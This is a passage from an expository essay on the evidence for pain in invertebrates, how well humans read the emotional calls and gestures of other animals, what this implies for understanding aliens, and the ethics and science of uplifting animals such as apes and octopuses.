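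This argument works only if the results are independent. Lidocaine silenced the octopus's nerves and reduced the cuttlefish's grooming, but both effects could follow from the same blocked signal, so they shouldn't count as two separate signs of feeling. A sign may also be missing only because nobody has looked for it properly. In 2017, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* noted that there were no reports of prolonged grooming of an injured body part in bees. By 2024, Gibbons and others had reported self-protective behaviour in bumblebees after a harmful stimulus.

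Some of these researchers mainly argue for caution. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, a study of prawns, concludes that ruling out sentience in crabs and their relatives would be unreasonable, and that these animals should therefore have legal protection. One can accept this and still think a prawn probably feels nothing.

Key and Brown draw the opposite conclusion from the octopus evidence. In older experiments, researchers removed a group of brain lobes that octopuses use to learn by touch. When one of these octopuses picked up an object and got a shock, it swam away quickly but kept hold of the object. They infer that whatever made it flee wasn't what normally teaches an octopus to let go, so learned avoidance isn't evidence of pain. They add that even an amputated arm will accept a piece of sardine but reject one soaked in bitter quinine.

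These experiments show that an octopus can do a lot without any central feeling, but not that an intact octopus feels nothing. An animal that felt the shock but had lost the circuit for letting go would also swim off with the object. Key and Brown also argue that awareness requires networks that monitor and predict what other networks are doing, and that octopus brains lack the wiring for this. But their theory is one of many, and Sinmez and colleagues find that no theory yet gives an agreed test of consciousness across species.

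The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a harder case for those who infer pain from trade-offs. It has 302 neurons, and it will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach the smell of food. Brown and Birch explain that it crosses more readily if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or it hasn't eaten for a few hours. *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* uses the worm to argue that the usual signs of pain are much less robust than researchers tend to suggest. Brown and Birch would keep the trade-off test but make it stricter, giving it more weight when an animal relies on memory, as the bees did, and when researchers know the brain mechanism involved.

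In a separate commentary, Simon Brown suggests that pain may seize an animal's attention and so make it harder, rather than easier, to weigh its other needs. Someone with a bad toothache, for example, may find it hard to think about lunch. If Brown is right, an animal that calmly weighs shocks against shelter may not be in much pain.

Artificial systems can perform some of the same functions. A cleaning robot monitors its battery and returns to its charger, but we don't usually conclude that a low battery feels bad to it. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between options that earned points, some of which also came with a described pain or pleasure. In at least one trade-off each, four of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, switched from mostly seeking points to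 mostly avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. The models weren't being injured, and they had learned from text by people who avoid pain, so mimicry could explain the result.

Sinmez and colleagues use comparisons with machines as a check. If a machine can perform a function and there is no independent evidence that it feels anything, the function alone isn't enough to show feeling in an animal. They add that this doesn't show that the function is irrelevant to feeling in animals, or that the machine definitely lacks feeling. So the comparison weakens the inference from any single test without making pain in octopuses or bees unlikely.

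### What we could expect of an alien

Almost any evolved creature whose body is hard to replace would need to avoid damage. How much damage it tolerates would depend on how easily it could repair itself. A shore crab can shed a leg and grow another, and an alien that regrew limbs in a day might do little to protect them. We could also expect an alien to weigh damage against other needs, since an animal that never risked injury for food would often go hungry. A worm with 302 neurons can make this trade-off, so a technological species surely could too.

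We can be much less sure that damage hurts the alien. Natural selection can favour a feeling only if it affects what the creature does. Two species might therefore come to avoid damage equally well, one with pain and one without, unless pain does something that other mechanisms can't do as efficiently. Brown and Birch point out that we don't know whether even humans can unconsciously make trade-offs between avoiding damage and meeting other needs. If we can't, that would be some reason to expect pain in an alien that makes them.

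The octopus experiments aren't a perfect guide to alien pain either, because octopuses inherited some of their signalling systems from an ancestor they share with us. An alien's pain, if it had any, would have to work in some other way, like the pain of the Martian that the philosopher David Lewis imagined.

We also couldn't assume that the same things would hurt. An octopus's arm pulls away from fresh water, which is harmless to us. In 2008, Thomas Park and colleagues found that naked mole-rats, which are mammals like us, hardly react when acid is injected into their feet. They may tolerate acid because carbon dioxide builds up in their crowded burrows. An alien might likewise be comfortable in a liquid that would burn us, yet need to avoid ordinary daylight.

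Some of the tests would be easier to use on aliens than others. Without knowing anything about an alien's nerves, researchers could offer it two rooms, see which one it left, and find out what it would give up to stay away. Painkillers would be of little use at first, because morphine doesn't seem to work as a painkiller even in shore crabs. If the alien ignored its wounds, it might still be in pain, or it might be like the squid, which becomes more sensitive all over its body after an injury.

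## How well humans and other animals read each other's feelings

An alien in pain might show it in a way no human would recognise. But people seem to read other animals' feelings without special tests. They hear a yelp and assume the dog is hurt, or a purr and assume the cat is content. Charles Darwin argued that humans and other animals inherited their ways of expressing emotion from common ancestors, so such judgements might often be right.

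### Why a stranger should understand

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin suggested how emotional calls began, in a passage quoted in *Humans recognize emotional arousal in vocalizations across all classes of terrestrial vertebrates* (Filippi, Congdon and colleagues, 2017). Every air-breathing vertebrate has a pipe for breathing that it can close. He thought that when early members of the group were strongly excited, their muscles contracted violently and forced out "purposeless sounds". If the sounds proved useful, natural selection could then have modified or strengthened them. Darwin also thought such calls were inherited rather than learned, partly because newborns already make them and different species share them, as Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*.

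Biologists have since worked out more of how arousal changes an animal's voice. Air from the lungs makes tissue in the throat vibrate, and the speed of the vibration sets the pitch. An aroused animal tenses its muscles, including those that stretch this tissue, so the pitch rises. If humans and frogs both inherited this arrangement, someone who has never heard a particular kind of frog could still tell which of its two croaks is more excited by judging the pitch as they would in a human voice. They could only guess if people had to learn each species' signals by living with it.

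Pitch alone doesn't show whether an animal's excitement is pleasant. In 1977 the biologist Eugene Morton compared the calls of many birds and mammals. According to *Human Novelty Response to Emotional Animal Vocalizations*, his rules link low, harsh sounds to aggression and high, pure tones to fear or friendliness. Fear is unpleasant and friendliness is pleasant, but a listener who applied these rules perfectly could still confuse them.

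### Strangers listening to calls

Filippi and colleagues tested the prediction on 75 speakers of English, German or Mandarin. Each person heard 90 pairs of calls, ten from each of nine species. Both calls in a pair came from the same animal, and the listener had to choose the one that expressed more arousal, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Caller | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago, approximate) | Correct answers |
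|---|---|---|
| Human (speaking Tamil) | – | 95% |
| Barbary macaque | 25 | 60% |
| Giant panda | 95 | 94% |
| Domestic pig | 95 | 68% |
| African bush elephant | 105 | 88% |
| American alligator | 300 | 87% |
| Black-capped chickadee | 300 | 85% |
| Common raven | 300 | 62% |
| Hourglass treefrog | 370 | 90% |

Listeners did better than chance for every species, and their native language made no measurable difference. Across species, they did best when the more aroused call was clearly higher in pitch or had more of its energy in the high frequencies, as Darwin's idea predicts.

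Oddly, listeners did worst with the macaque, our closest relative in the set. One likely explanation is that the pairs weren't equally difficult. For the macaques, the difference in arousal depended on how long ago something had disturbed the animal; for the frogs, on how far a contest between males had escalated; and for the pandas, on how much the animal was moving. Filippi and colleagues don't claim that these differences were the same size, so we can't tell from the scores which species is easiest to read. The calls for four of the species, including the alligator and the panda, also came from their young, and infant distress calls may be unusually alike across species.

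In *Humans read emotional arousal in monkey vocalizations*, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2022) gave listeners a harder version of the task, using pairs of coos and pairs of screams from young rhesus macaques. Macaques coo to keep in touch, among other things. The researchers recorded coos while each monkey sat alone in a cage with a masked stranger staring at it, and measured how much its cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. They paired a coo from a monkey with a large rise with one from a monkey with a small rise. Each pair of screams came from one monkey, which had screamed once after rough physical contact and once after a confrontation without contact.

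The 113 listeners who had never worked with these monkeys scored 57.8% on coos and 52.2% on screams, where chance was again 50%. These scores are low, but even the calmer monkeys in this experiment were probably quite upset, so listeners had little difference to hear. Twelve people who worked with macaques scored 59.4% on screams but did no better than the novices on coos.

Some pairs contained one coo and one scream. The experienced listeners chose the scream as the more intense call 82% of the time, and several explained that they knew macaques scream mostly during fights. The novices chose it 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Schwartz and Gouzoules suggest that novices judge a monkey's call much as they would judge a human voice. People scream in joy and fun as well as in fear, so a human listener may not learn much from a scream alone. If this is right, anthropomorphism works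 only when the animal has inherited the same link between feeling and sound that humans have.

How closely a species is related to us seems to affect how well we read its calls, but it isn't the whole explanation. In *Humans recognize affective cues in primate vocalizations* (2023), Debracque, Slocombe and colleagues asked 68 people to sort calls into threats, distress calls and friendly calls, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Listeners beat chance on all three kinds of chimpanzee call. They also beat chance on bonobos' distress and friendly calls, but not on bonobos' threats or any kind of rhesus macaque call. When they only had to decide whether a call was, for example, a distress call or something else, so that guessing would be right half the time, they beat chance on macaques' distress and friendly calls too.

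Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to us, so relatedness can't explain why people understood the threats of one and not the other. Bonobo calls can be up to an octave higher, and participants often said the calls sounded strange. The simplest explanation is that relatives are easier to understand because they usually sound like us, so the advantage shrinks when a close relative's voice has changed.

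Other animals also respond to the calls of different species. Filippi and colleagues cite a study in which mother deer reacted to the distress calls of several other mammals' infants if the pitch fell within the range deer respond to. A mother deer could do this without understanding anything about the infant, just by approaching any cry in that range. In a forest, this rule would usually lead her to a fawn.

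### Excited, but happy or unhappy?

Filippi and colleagues used only calls from unpleasant situations, so their experiment couldn't test valence. Greenall, Cornu and colleagues (2022), in *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception*, tested arousal and valence separately. Their 1,024 respondents, from 48 countries, compared pairs of calls by horses, pigs, goats, cattle, wild boars and Przewalski's horses (a wild relative of the domestic horse), as well as nonsense speech by human actors. The two calls had the same valence when the question was about arousal, and similar arousal when it was about valence. They were also of the same type, such as two grunts from one pig, so listeners couldn't rely on the obvious difference between a grunt and a squeal.

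The researchers judged arousal by heart rate in the domestic animals and by movement in the wild ones. They judged valence by the situation, such as waiting for food or being separated from companions, and checked it against the animal's behaviour. Respondents could answer "not sure", but the researchers excluded those answers from the analysis, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

People judged arousal and valence about equally well overall, with 54.1% and 55.3% of answers correct. But scores for arousal stayed between 49% and 59% for every species, while scores for valence ranged from 33% to 68%. Listeners who heard no difference between two calls would score about 50%, so a score of 33% means that they heard a difference but usually misinterpreted it. They mistook contented calls for unhappy ones with Przewalski's horses and, less often, with cattle.

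People may have made this error by assuming that the shorter call came from the better situation, which tends to be true across mammals. A larger difference in length between two calls helped people judge pigs, but it led to more mistakes with Przewalski's horses. The same respondents did well with domestic horses, so a rule that works for one species can apparently fail for a very close relative. The evidence on Przewalski's horses is thin because it comes from only four pairs of calls.

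How often people met a species made no detectable difference to their scores, although those who worked with animals did slightly better. Respondents scored somewhat higher on domestic species than on wild ones, but the statistical support for this was weak, and only two of the species were wild.

People do much better when the calls are of different types. *Humans can identify reward-related call types of chickens* (McGrath, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with hens that had learned that certain sounds meant they were about to get mealworms, ordinary food or a place to dust-bathe. The researchers recorded the calls hens made while waiting for these rewards, and the calls they made when no reward was coming. Then 194 people listened to 16 recordings and said which kind each was. They were right 69% of the time, when guessing would have got 50%, and experience with chickens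 made no difference. But the reward calls were short clucks and the others were long whines and wails, so this task was easier than telling two grunts apart. Listeners also had to judge only whether the hen was expecting a reward. It is reasonable to suppose that a hen expecting mealworms is pleased, but the experiment didn't measure that.

People also have mixed success in reading chimpanzee calls. Kamiloğlu, Slocombe and colleagues (2020), in *Human listeners' perception of behavioural context and core affect dimensions*, played 155 calls by 66 chimpanzees to 310 people. The listeners judged arousal and valence better than chance. They recognised unpleasant states better than pleasant ones, and tended to hear chimpanzees as unhappier than they were. They couldn't pick out a call's situation from a list of ten that included being tickled and finding something frightening. But a much larger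 group matched most calls to their situations when asked about one situation at a time.

Maier and colleagues found that people judged the valence of rat calls better than their arousal, which looks like the opposite of the usual pattern. Rats make long calls at around 22 kilohertz when they are frightened and short, warbling ones at around 50 kilohertz when they play. Most of this sound is too high for people to hear, so the researchers lowered the pitch and asked 19 people whether each recording expressed fear, concern, joy or satisfaction. They estimated that listeners had an 89% chance of getting the valence right and a 43% chance of getting the arousal right. The arousal figure isn't reliably different from the 50% expected by chance.

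Listeners heard only one recording of each kind of call, at three pitches, so their success at judging valence might not extend to other rats. Still, it suggests that people can recognize valence in another species' calls when the calls differ enough from each other, even if their ancestors could never have heard such calls. The arousal result is less informative. The researchers assumed that both rats were highly aroused and counted "fear" and "joy" as correct. Listeners also had no calm rat for comparison, whereas most of the other experiments let people compare two calls.

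Together, the experiments suggest that people judge arousal more dependably than valence, though not always more accurately. People who misjudge valence may confidently take a contented animal for a miserable one, whereas those who can't hear how aroused an animal is are usually just guessing.

### What ape gestures mean

Chimpanzees and bonobos also communicate with their hands and bodies. In *Towards a great ape dictionary* (Graham and Hobaiter, 2023), 5,656 people with no experience of working with primates each watched 20 short videos of apes gesturing and chose one of four meanings for each. The researchers already had an independent way to establish what a gesture meant, because an ape usually stops gesturing once it gets the response it wants. If a chimpanzee scratches itself loudly and stops when another starts to groom it, the scratch presumably meant "groom me".

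Viewers were right 52% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. A one-line description of the situation raised this only to 57%. Viewers beat chance on every type of gesture except shaking an object. Apes use that gesture to ask for sex or grooming, but also to make another ape move away, so it isn't surprising that people found it confusing.

Graham and Hobaiter leave open how people understand ape gestures. Humans might have inherited the gestures. An earlier study supports this idea, having found that children aged one and two use more than 50 gestures from the ape repertoire. Alternatively, people might work out the meanings because they have similar bodies and social goals to apes, and because some gestures resemble the action they ask for, such as a push that means "move over". This second explanation requires a body enough like the ape's, but no inherited knowledge of gestures.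 Someone watching an octopus ask another octopus to move over would have far fewer clues.

The meanings were also requests rather than feelings. A viewer can tell that a bonobo wants to be groomed without knowing whether it is anxious, bored or itchy.

### Judging the dog by the event

People have lived with dogs for a long time and are very confident that they can read dogs' moods. Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong* describes a test of that confidence by the animal welfare scientist Holly Molinaro and colleagues. Molinaro filmed Oliver, a 14-year-old pointer-beagle cross, in situations he was thought to like, such as play and praise, and in others he was thought to dislike, such as a scolding or the presence of a cat. The researchers then showed the clips to 400 students. The students could tell the good situations from the bad when the clips had their original background,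 but on average they couldn't when they saw only Oliver against a black background.

The first experiment had already suggested that people were judging the situation rather than the dog. In a second experiment, 513 people watched clips in which the researchers had combined the reaction of a dog named Oliver to one thing with footage of another. In one clip he seemed to be looking at a toy, but he had really been reacting to a vacuum cleaner. On average, viewers rated him as happy if the event looked pleasant and unhappy if it looked unpleasant, whatever he was doing. According to ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025), people who saw the same footage of the dog described him as agitated when it was paired with a vacuum cleaner, and as happy and calm when it was paired with a leash.

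The dog researcher Zsófia Virányi objected that the experiment shows only how people read one dog, Oliver, in these situations. His floppy ears are harder to read than pointed, mobile ones. The objection is fair, and an experiment with many dogs might show that some are much easier to read.

Relying on the situation is also reasonable. Someone who sees a leash and knows that most dogs love walks will usually be right about the dog's mood, as the students were with the original clips. But this takes knowledge of dogs and leashes, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about an alien. The human visitors in Freitas's story of the animal with "badweather" went wrong because they couldn't see what had provoked its behaviour, while Molinaro's viewers mistakenly believed they had seen what the dog was reacting to.

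In many of these studies, the researchers also depend on the situation, classing a call or a clip as negative because the animal was alone, scolded or denied food. Heart rate can provide a separate check on arousal, but no equally simple measurement shows whether an animal likes what is happening to it. This is a modest weakness with a familiar mammal, because we also know what it will work to get and to avoid.

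Molinaro and Wynne (2025), in *Paw-spective shift*, then tested whether people's own moods change how they read a dog's emotions. They showed students pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures, followed by nine clips of three dogs against a black background. They expected people in a good mood to see the dogs as happier, since earlier research had often found a similar effect with human faces. In the first experiment, with 291 students and pictures that included no animals, the pictures changed the students' moods but not their ratings of the dogs.

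The second experiment, with 296 students, used pictures of dogs. This time mood did make a difference, and students whom the pictures had cheered up rated the dogs in the clips as sadder than those the pictures had upset did. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and ratings of arousal didn't change.

Molinaro and Wynne considered several explanations and found none that fully fitted. Only dog pictures had the effect, so people may have been comparing the dogs with one another, which would make an ordinary dog look sad after a series of happy ones. If so, mood wasn't the cause. Either way, the students' judgements of valence depended partly on something other than the dog they were judging.

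### Partners who needn't know each other's feelings

Dogs and people have lived together for at least 15,000 years, and they understand each other to some extent. Dogs follow a pointing finger, and Filippi and colleagues cite experiments showing that dogs can tell positive from negative emotion in the voices of both humans and other dogs.

Humans and animals sometimes seem to understand each other when they don't. The guilty look that many owners see in a dog that has misbehaved is a reaction to the owner's anger, and may well be a sign of fear. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz had owners forbid their dogs to eat a treat and then leave the room. She sometimes misled the owners about what the dog had done while they were away. The dogs looked "guilty" when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. The look still works as a signal, because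 an owner who sees it may stop scolding.

Domestication can also change an animal's signals without changing its feelings. Greenall and colleagues point out that people may have become better at reading domestic animals, but that the animals may instead have become better at influencing people, or people may have preferred animals whose expressions looked human. Dogs' eyebrows could be an example. In 2019 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, while wolves barely have one. Raising the eyebrow makes a dog's eyes look larger and its face look like a sad person's. If people took better care of dogs that made this face, the muscle could have spread even if the dogs weren't sad. This would be close to what Schwitzgebel and Pober call mimicry, since the expression would have evolved because of its effect on people.

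Honeyguides are a cleaner test, because nobody has domesticated them. These African birds lead people to wild bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees, open the nest and take the honey, and the bird eats the leftover wax. In northern Mozambique, Yao honey hunters call the birds with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues tested this call in 2016 by playing either it or another sound while walking through the bush. The call raised the chance that a honeyguide would lead them from about 33% to 66%, and the overall chance of finding a nest from about 17% to 54%.

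Hadza hunters in Tanzania use a melodious whistle instead of this call, and in 2023 Spottiswoode and Brian Wood reported that honeyguides in each place respond more to the local signal than to the foreign one. The call therefore isn't an expression of emotion that birds and humans both inherited. The birds seem to learn what local people do when looking for honey, and they don't need to know what honey tastes like to a human or whether the hunter is hungry or cheerful.

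The hunters don't necessarily feel affection for the honeyguide either. Wood and colleagues found in 2014 that Hadza hunters often hide, bury or burn the leftover comb, which keeps the bird hungry so that it goes on guiding them. The hunters know well what the bird wants and use this knowledge partly to withhold its reward. The partnership survives because the signals are reliable and both sides benefit often enough to continue.

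Humans and aliens could perhaps work together in the same way. They would need a few signals that both could recognise and something that each could get more easily with the other's help. Years of successful cooperation would show that each side had learned to predict the other's behaviour in the situations that mattered to it, but not that either knew when the other was suffering.

### Without a common ancestor

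People unfamiliar with frogs or alligators can still hear arousal in their calls. The best explanation is that humans and these animals all inherited lungs, a windpipe and a nervous system that tenses the muscles in an emergency. An alien would have inherited none of this from our ancestors, so we would lack the main reason to trust a human listener's judgment of its calls.

Physics might help us read an alien's calls. Birds produce sound with the syrinx, an organ at the bottom of the windpipe that other vertebrates lack, and people still judged the chickadees' arousal correctly 85% of the time. Tighter tissue vibrates faster in any throat, so an alien that called by forcing gas past stretched tissue, and whose muscles tightened when it was excited, would probably become shriller too. But an alien that went limp in danger would sound calm to us when it was most alarmed, and one that communicated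 by scent would make no calls for us to judge. Cuttlefish already signal to each other largely by changing their skin patterns. The listening experiments also included only vertebrate calls.

The prospects are worse for judging valence, which is whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Physics gives no obvious reason why pleasure should sound one way and distress another, and people already get the two backwards when they listen to a wild horse. People can also judge a feeling from the event that prompted it, but with an alien this would work only if they knew which events it welcomes.

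People who worked with macaques knew what a scream meant because they had seen when macaques scream. A patient observer could learn to read an alien's signals in the same way. The observer would first have to find out what the alien approaches and what it avoids, and then note which signals accompany each.

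## What an uplifted animal would keep and what would change

If an uplifted animal could explain its signals, people wouldn't have to decode them. How much it could tell us about its species would depend on how much of the original animal was left. Whether people should create one depends partly on what animals of that species want before anyone changes them.

### Would an animal choose uplift?

In 2006, the futurist Dvorsky proposed a duty to uplift great apes and other highly intelligent animals once the technology exists. *All Together Now*, the full version of his argument, relies on two ideas from Rawls's theory of justice.

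Primary goods are things that any rational person is supposed to want. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect.

The other is the veil of ignorance. To find fair rules for a society, Rawls imagined people agreeing on them without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or values. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to reject rules that are hard on the poor. Rawls thought people in this position would choose rules that make the worst position in society as good as possible, a strategy known as maximin.

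Dvorsky's argument then runs as follows:

1. The veil already hides people's strength, intelligence and psychology, so it should hide their species too.
2. Anyone behind it would count life as an ape, elephant or dolphin in the middle of an advanced human civilisation among the worst outcomes.
3. Such an animal lacks the abilities it would need to take part in society. Once technology can supply them, uplift becomes a primary good that the animal is missing.
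4. People who want to improve the worst position would therefore provide for uplift.
5. Animals would choose the same if they could reason behind the veil, so humans may presume their consent, as they must with young children.

The argument depends on who is behind the veil. Rawls's choosers know that they are free and equal persons with two "moral powers", the ability to form and revise a view of what is good for them and the ability to act on a sense of justice. Rawls later made primary goods depend explicitly on this conception of a person, rather than on psychology alone. So when Dvorsky puts an animal behind the veil as a free and rational decision-maker, he has already given it interests like ours. A rational chooser might well dread becoming a chimpanzee, but it doesn't follow that a chimpanzee misses the things the chooser would lose.

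Hauskeller (2018) makes this objection in *Do Animals Have a Bad Life?*, arguing that even if some things are objectively good, each species has its own set of goods, which depends on its nature. A life without novels would then be no worse for a chimpanzee than a life without nests in trees is for us, and we would have no duty to uplift chimpanzees on the grounds that their lives are worse than ours.

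Dvorsky considers a similar complaint, that justice requires only letting animals be happy as animals. He replies that nobody can live a just life without a fair share of primary goods. But this reply assumes that uplift is a primary good for animals, which the critics deny.

Paul Raven made a different argument on the blog Velcro City, in *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* (2011). He argued that if apes are already persons, they have a right not to have their whole way of being changed without their consent. If they aren't, the uplifters are assuming that the human condition is better and that apes would be thankful for it. He added that the apes would bear all the risk. That risk matters for maximin, because someone behind the veil might turn out to be one of the early failures.

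Dvorsky also suggests uplifting a few individuals first and asking whether they welcome the change. Raven accepts that they might be grateful. But their gratitude would show only that uplift suits animals who have been through it, and human parents, teachers and genes might have given them the standards they used to judge it. If Bostrom is right about instrumental goals, an ape that understood the offer would have a reason to accept it, since better thinking helps with almost any goal, but also a reason to refuse, since it might stop caring about what it cares about now.

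The best reply to these objections assumes much less about the animal. Magaña and Paez start from the harms that animals suffer because they can't express their interests as they see them, organise themselves or hold their representatives to account. They argue that we would have a duty, which other considerations could outweigh, to give animals the abilities they need for democratic politics. This argument applies to a chimpanzee that has interests a vote would protect, such as not living in a small cage, even if it doesn't want a vote for its own sake.

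This avoids the assumption that animals want what we want, but it works only if uplifted animals still share the interests of the rest of their species. An uplifted chimpanzee that had grown fond of cities might represent forest chimpanzees poorly. So the ethical argument depends on the factual question of which interests animals keep after uplift.

### Apes who grew up with people

Psychologists have long tried one half of uplift, giving apes a human upbringing without changing their genes. They call this enculturation. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* quotes the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg, who wanted to find out how far an ape could absorb "civilizing influences" before its genes limited it.

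Raising chimpanzees in human homes did not teach them to speak. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees* attributes this partly to their anatomy, and later researchers turned to hand signs and printed symbols. In the 1970s a chimpanzee called Nim learned signs while living with people in New York. James Marsh, who directed a documentary about him, thought that Nim's chimpanzee nature had remained strong and that people had blighted his life by projecting human qualities onto him.

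The most successful pupil was Kanzi, a bonobo who lived from 1980 to 2025. His adoptive mother Matata, also a bonobo, raised him, but he had frequent contact with people. Linguistic Discovery's *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?* recounts that the first lessons were meant for Matata, who had grown up in the wild and never mastered them, but Kanzi had been watching. McDonald, Sevcik and colleagues reported that he and another bonobo learned lexigrams, symbols that each stand for a word, by seeing others use them. Kanzi's board eventually had 395 lexigrams.

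Kanzi also came to understand some spoken English. In 1993 the primatologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported his responses to 660 commands, many of them deliberately odd, such as putting pine needles in the refrigerator. The speaker stood behind a one-way mirror for 416 of these, so that Kanzi couldn't follow a glance or gesture.

An ape could obey many of the commands just by knowing the nouns. Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, therefore focused on 20 pairs of commands in which word order matters, such as pouring the Coke in the lemonade and pouring the lemonade in the Coke. By his count, Kanzi understood the order in both commands in 14 pairs. An ape that knew the words but guessed the order would get both right in about five pairs.

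The scoring involved some judgement. When Kanzi was told to put some water on a carrot, he threw the carrot outdoors into heavy rain, and the researchers marked him correct. The psychologist Clive Wynne called the scoring extremely generous, partly because Kanzi sometimes obeyed only after several repetitions. Schoenemann answers that hesitating isn't the same as reversing the word order, and that Kanzi rarely reversed it. That seems right, but word order is a small part of grammar. Kanzi did much worse when a command joined two things with "and". Children are also slow to learn how words group into phrases, but Kanzi never learned it at all.

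*Nonhuman Primates do Declare!* compared two bonobos and a chimpanzee with two children. The apes commented on things, including past and future events, but spontaneous comments made up a smaller share of their communication than of the children's. Most people match the invented word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. In *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*, the bonobo Kanzi showed no such tendency, despite hearing English for most of his life.

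Researchers have also used his symbols to ask him about bonobo calls. For *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, a study published in 2025, they played him the calls of other bonobos and let him choose a lexigram. Alarm calls brought to mind both a feeling and a kind of object, while food calls brought to mind neither. This is about as close as anyone has come to having an animal explain its own species' signals, though the evidence comes from only one animal.

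### Imaginary juice

In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested whether Kanzi could follow a game of make-believe. An experimenter pretended to fill two empty, transparent cups from an empty jug, pretended to pour one cup back into the jug, and asked where the juice was. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026), Kanzi pointed to the right cup in 34 of 50 trials, with no reward for doing so. With imaginary grapes, he was right in 31 of 45. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he picked the real juice 14 times out of 18, so he probably didn't believe the pretend juice was there.

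The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez offers a simpler explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi may have learned to point at cups with something in them. When both cups looked empty, he may have chosen the one that nobody had tipped out, in case it held something he couldn't see. The real-juice test doesn't rule this out, because an ape hoping for a hidden drop would still prefer a cup that was visibly full. Daniel Povinelli raises a similar doubt in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*

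Even if Kanzi imagined the juice, he was following a game people had set up. The psychologist Paul Harris points out in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that two-year-old children routinely start such games themselves.

Bastos and Krupenye think the ability probably goes back six to nine million years, to the last common ancestor of humans and bonobos. One unusual bonobo is weak evidence for that. His training with symbols may have helped him show an ability that other bonobos also have, or it may have given him the ability. Bastos hopes to find out by testing apes that haven't spent their lives around people, according to Science News Explores' *A bonobo’s imaginary tea party hints that apes can pretend*.

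Stone toolmaking is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Kanzi learned to strike sharp flakes from stones. Savage-Rumbaugh (2005) contrasts bonobos like him with P-Suke, who did not have Kanzi's upbringing and still refused to hold a rock in each hand after more than 100 attempts to teach him. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* describes eleven chimpanzees that handled the materials willingly but never made a flake or used the ready-made ones they were given.

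Upbringing might make this difference in more than one way. *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes* presents evidence that human-raised apes pay more attention to people and imitate them more readily, which could improve their scores without changing how they think. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes a stronger hypothesis, that a human upbringing transforms an ape's mental development and gives it skills its species otherwise lacks. On either view, the ape must have inherited a brain that could learn these things. But *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* warns against using human-raised apes to work out what their wild relatives or ancestors can do.

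### Human cells and genes in other animals

An uplifter would probably change the brain directly, and a few experiments have done this on a small scale. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues put immature human glial cells, which support neurons, into the brains of newborn mice. As adults, these mice made fewer mistakes escaping a maze and were better at noticing that an object had moved. They also learned sooner to freeze at a tone that came before an electric shock. Mice given mouse glial cells showed no such improvement. *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research* mentions the experiment as a possible reason to take cognitive enhancement seriously now. But in the shock test, the mice only learned faster to fear something that any mouse would avoid.

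Human neurons can also contribute to an animal's behaviour. In 2022 Omer Revah and colleagues transplanted small clusters of human brain tissue into newborn rats. They later activated the human neurons with light and gave the rats water when they licked in response. The rats learned to lick when the light came on, but their motive was still a rat's thirst. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* suggests that future transplants of this kind may be more likely to enhance an animal's abilities than transplants of other human cells.

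The work closest to uplift used rhesus macaques. In 2019 Bing Su and colleagues reported that macaques carrying the human version of *MCPH1*, a gene that affects brain growth, had brains that matured more slowly, as human brains do, but grew no larger. In tests of short-term memory for images, they remembered better and responded faster than ordinary macaques. Only five of the modified macaques survived to take the tests.

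None of these experiments gave an animal a recognisably human goal or emotion, but the researchers mostly measured learning and memory, which isn't a good way to find one. The results do suggest that an animal's abilities can improve while it goes on wanting the usual things, as we would expect if intelligence and final goals can vary separately.

### A chimpanzee and an octopus

A chimpanzee would bring many of its own needs and drives to uplift. Young chimpanzees nurse for four or five years, and those that lose their mothers, even after weaning, are less likely to survive. Adult males put great effort into gaining rank, and make and break alliances to do it. In 1980, two males at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands attacked the male who had risen above them, and he died of his wounds.

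Greater intelligence wouldn't obviously remove any of this. An uplifted chimpanzee might mourn its mother and plan a friend's downfall over several years, and people would understand both, since humans and chimpanzees inherited similar attachments and rivalries from the same ancestors. People could still misread its face and voice, as they do with ordinary chimpanzees.

An uplifted octopus would keep much less that we recognise. Octopuses live short, solitary lives, and their mothers die at about the time they hatch, so they have no parent to miss and no group in which to gain status. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, so making its central brain more intelligent might produce an animal that could discuss its plans but was sometimes surprised by what its arms were doing.

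An uplifted octopus would also need time to learn, and extending its life could change its motives. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, which lie near the eyes, from female octopuses that were guarding eggs. They abandoned the eggs, started eating again and lived much longer. Using this method to extend an octopus's life would also remove the nearest thing it has to maternal devotion.

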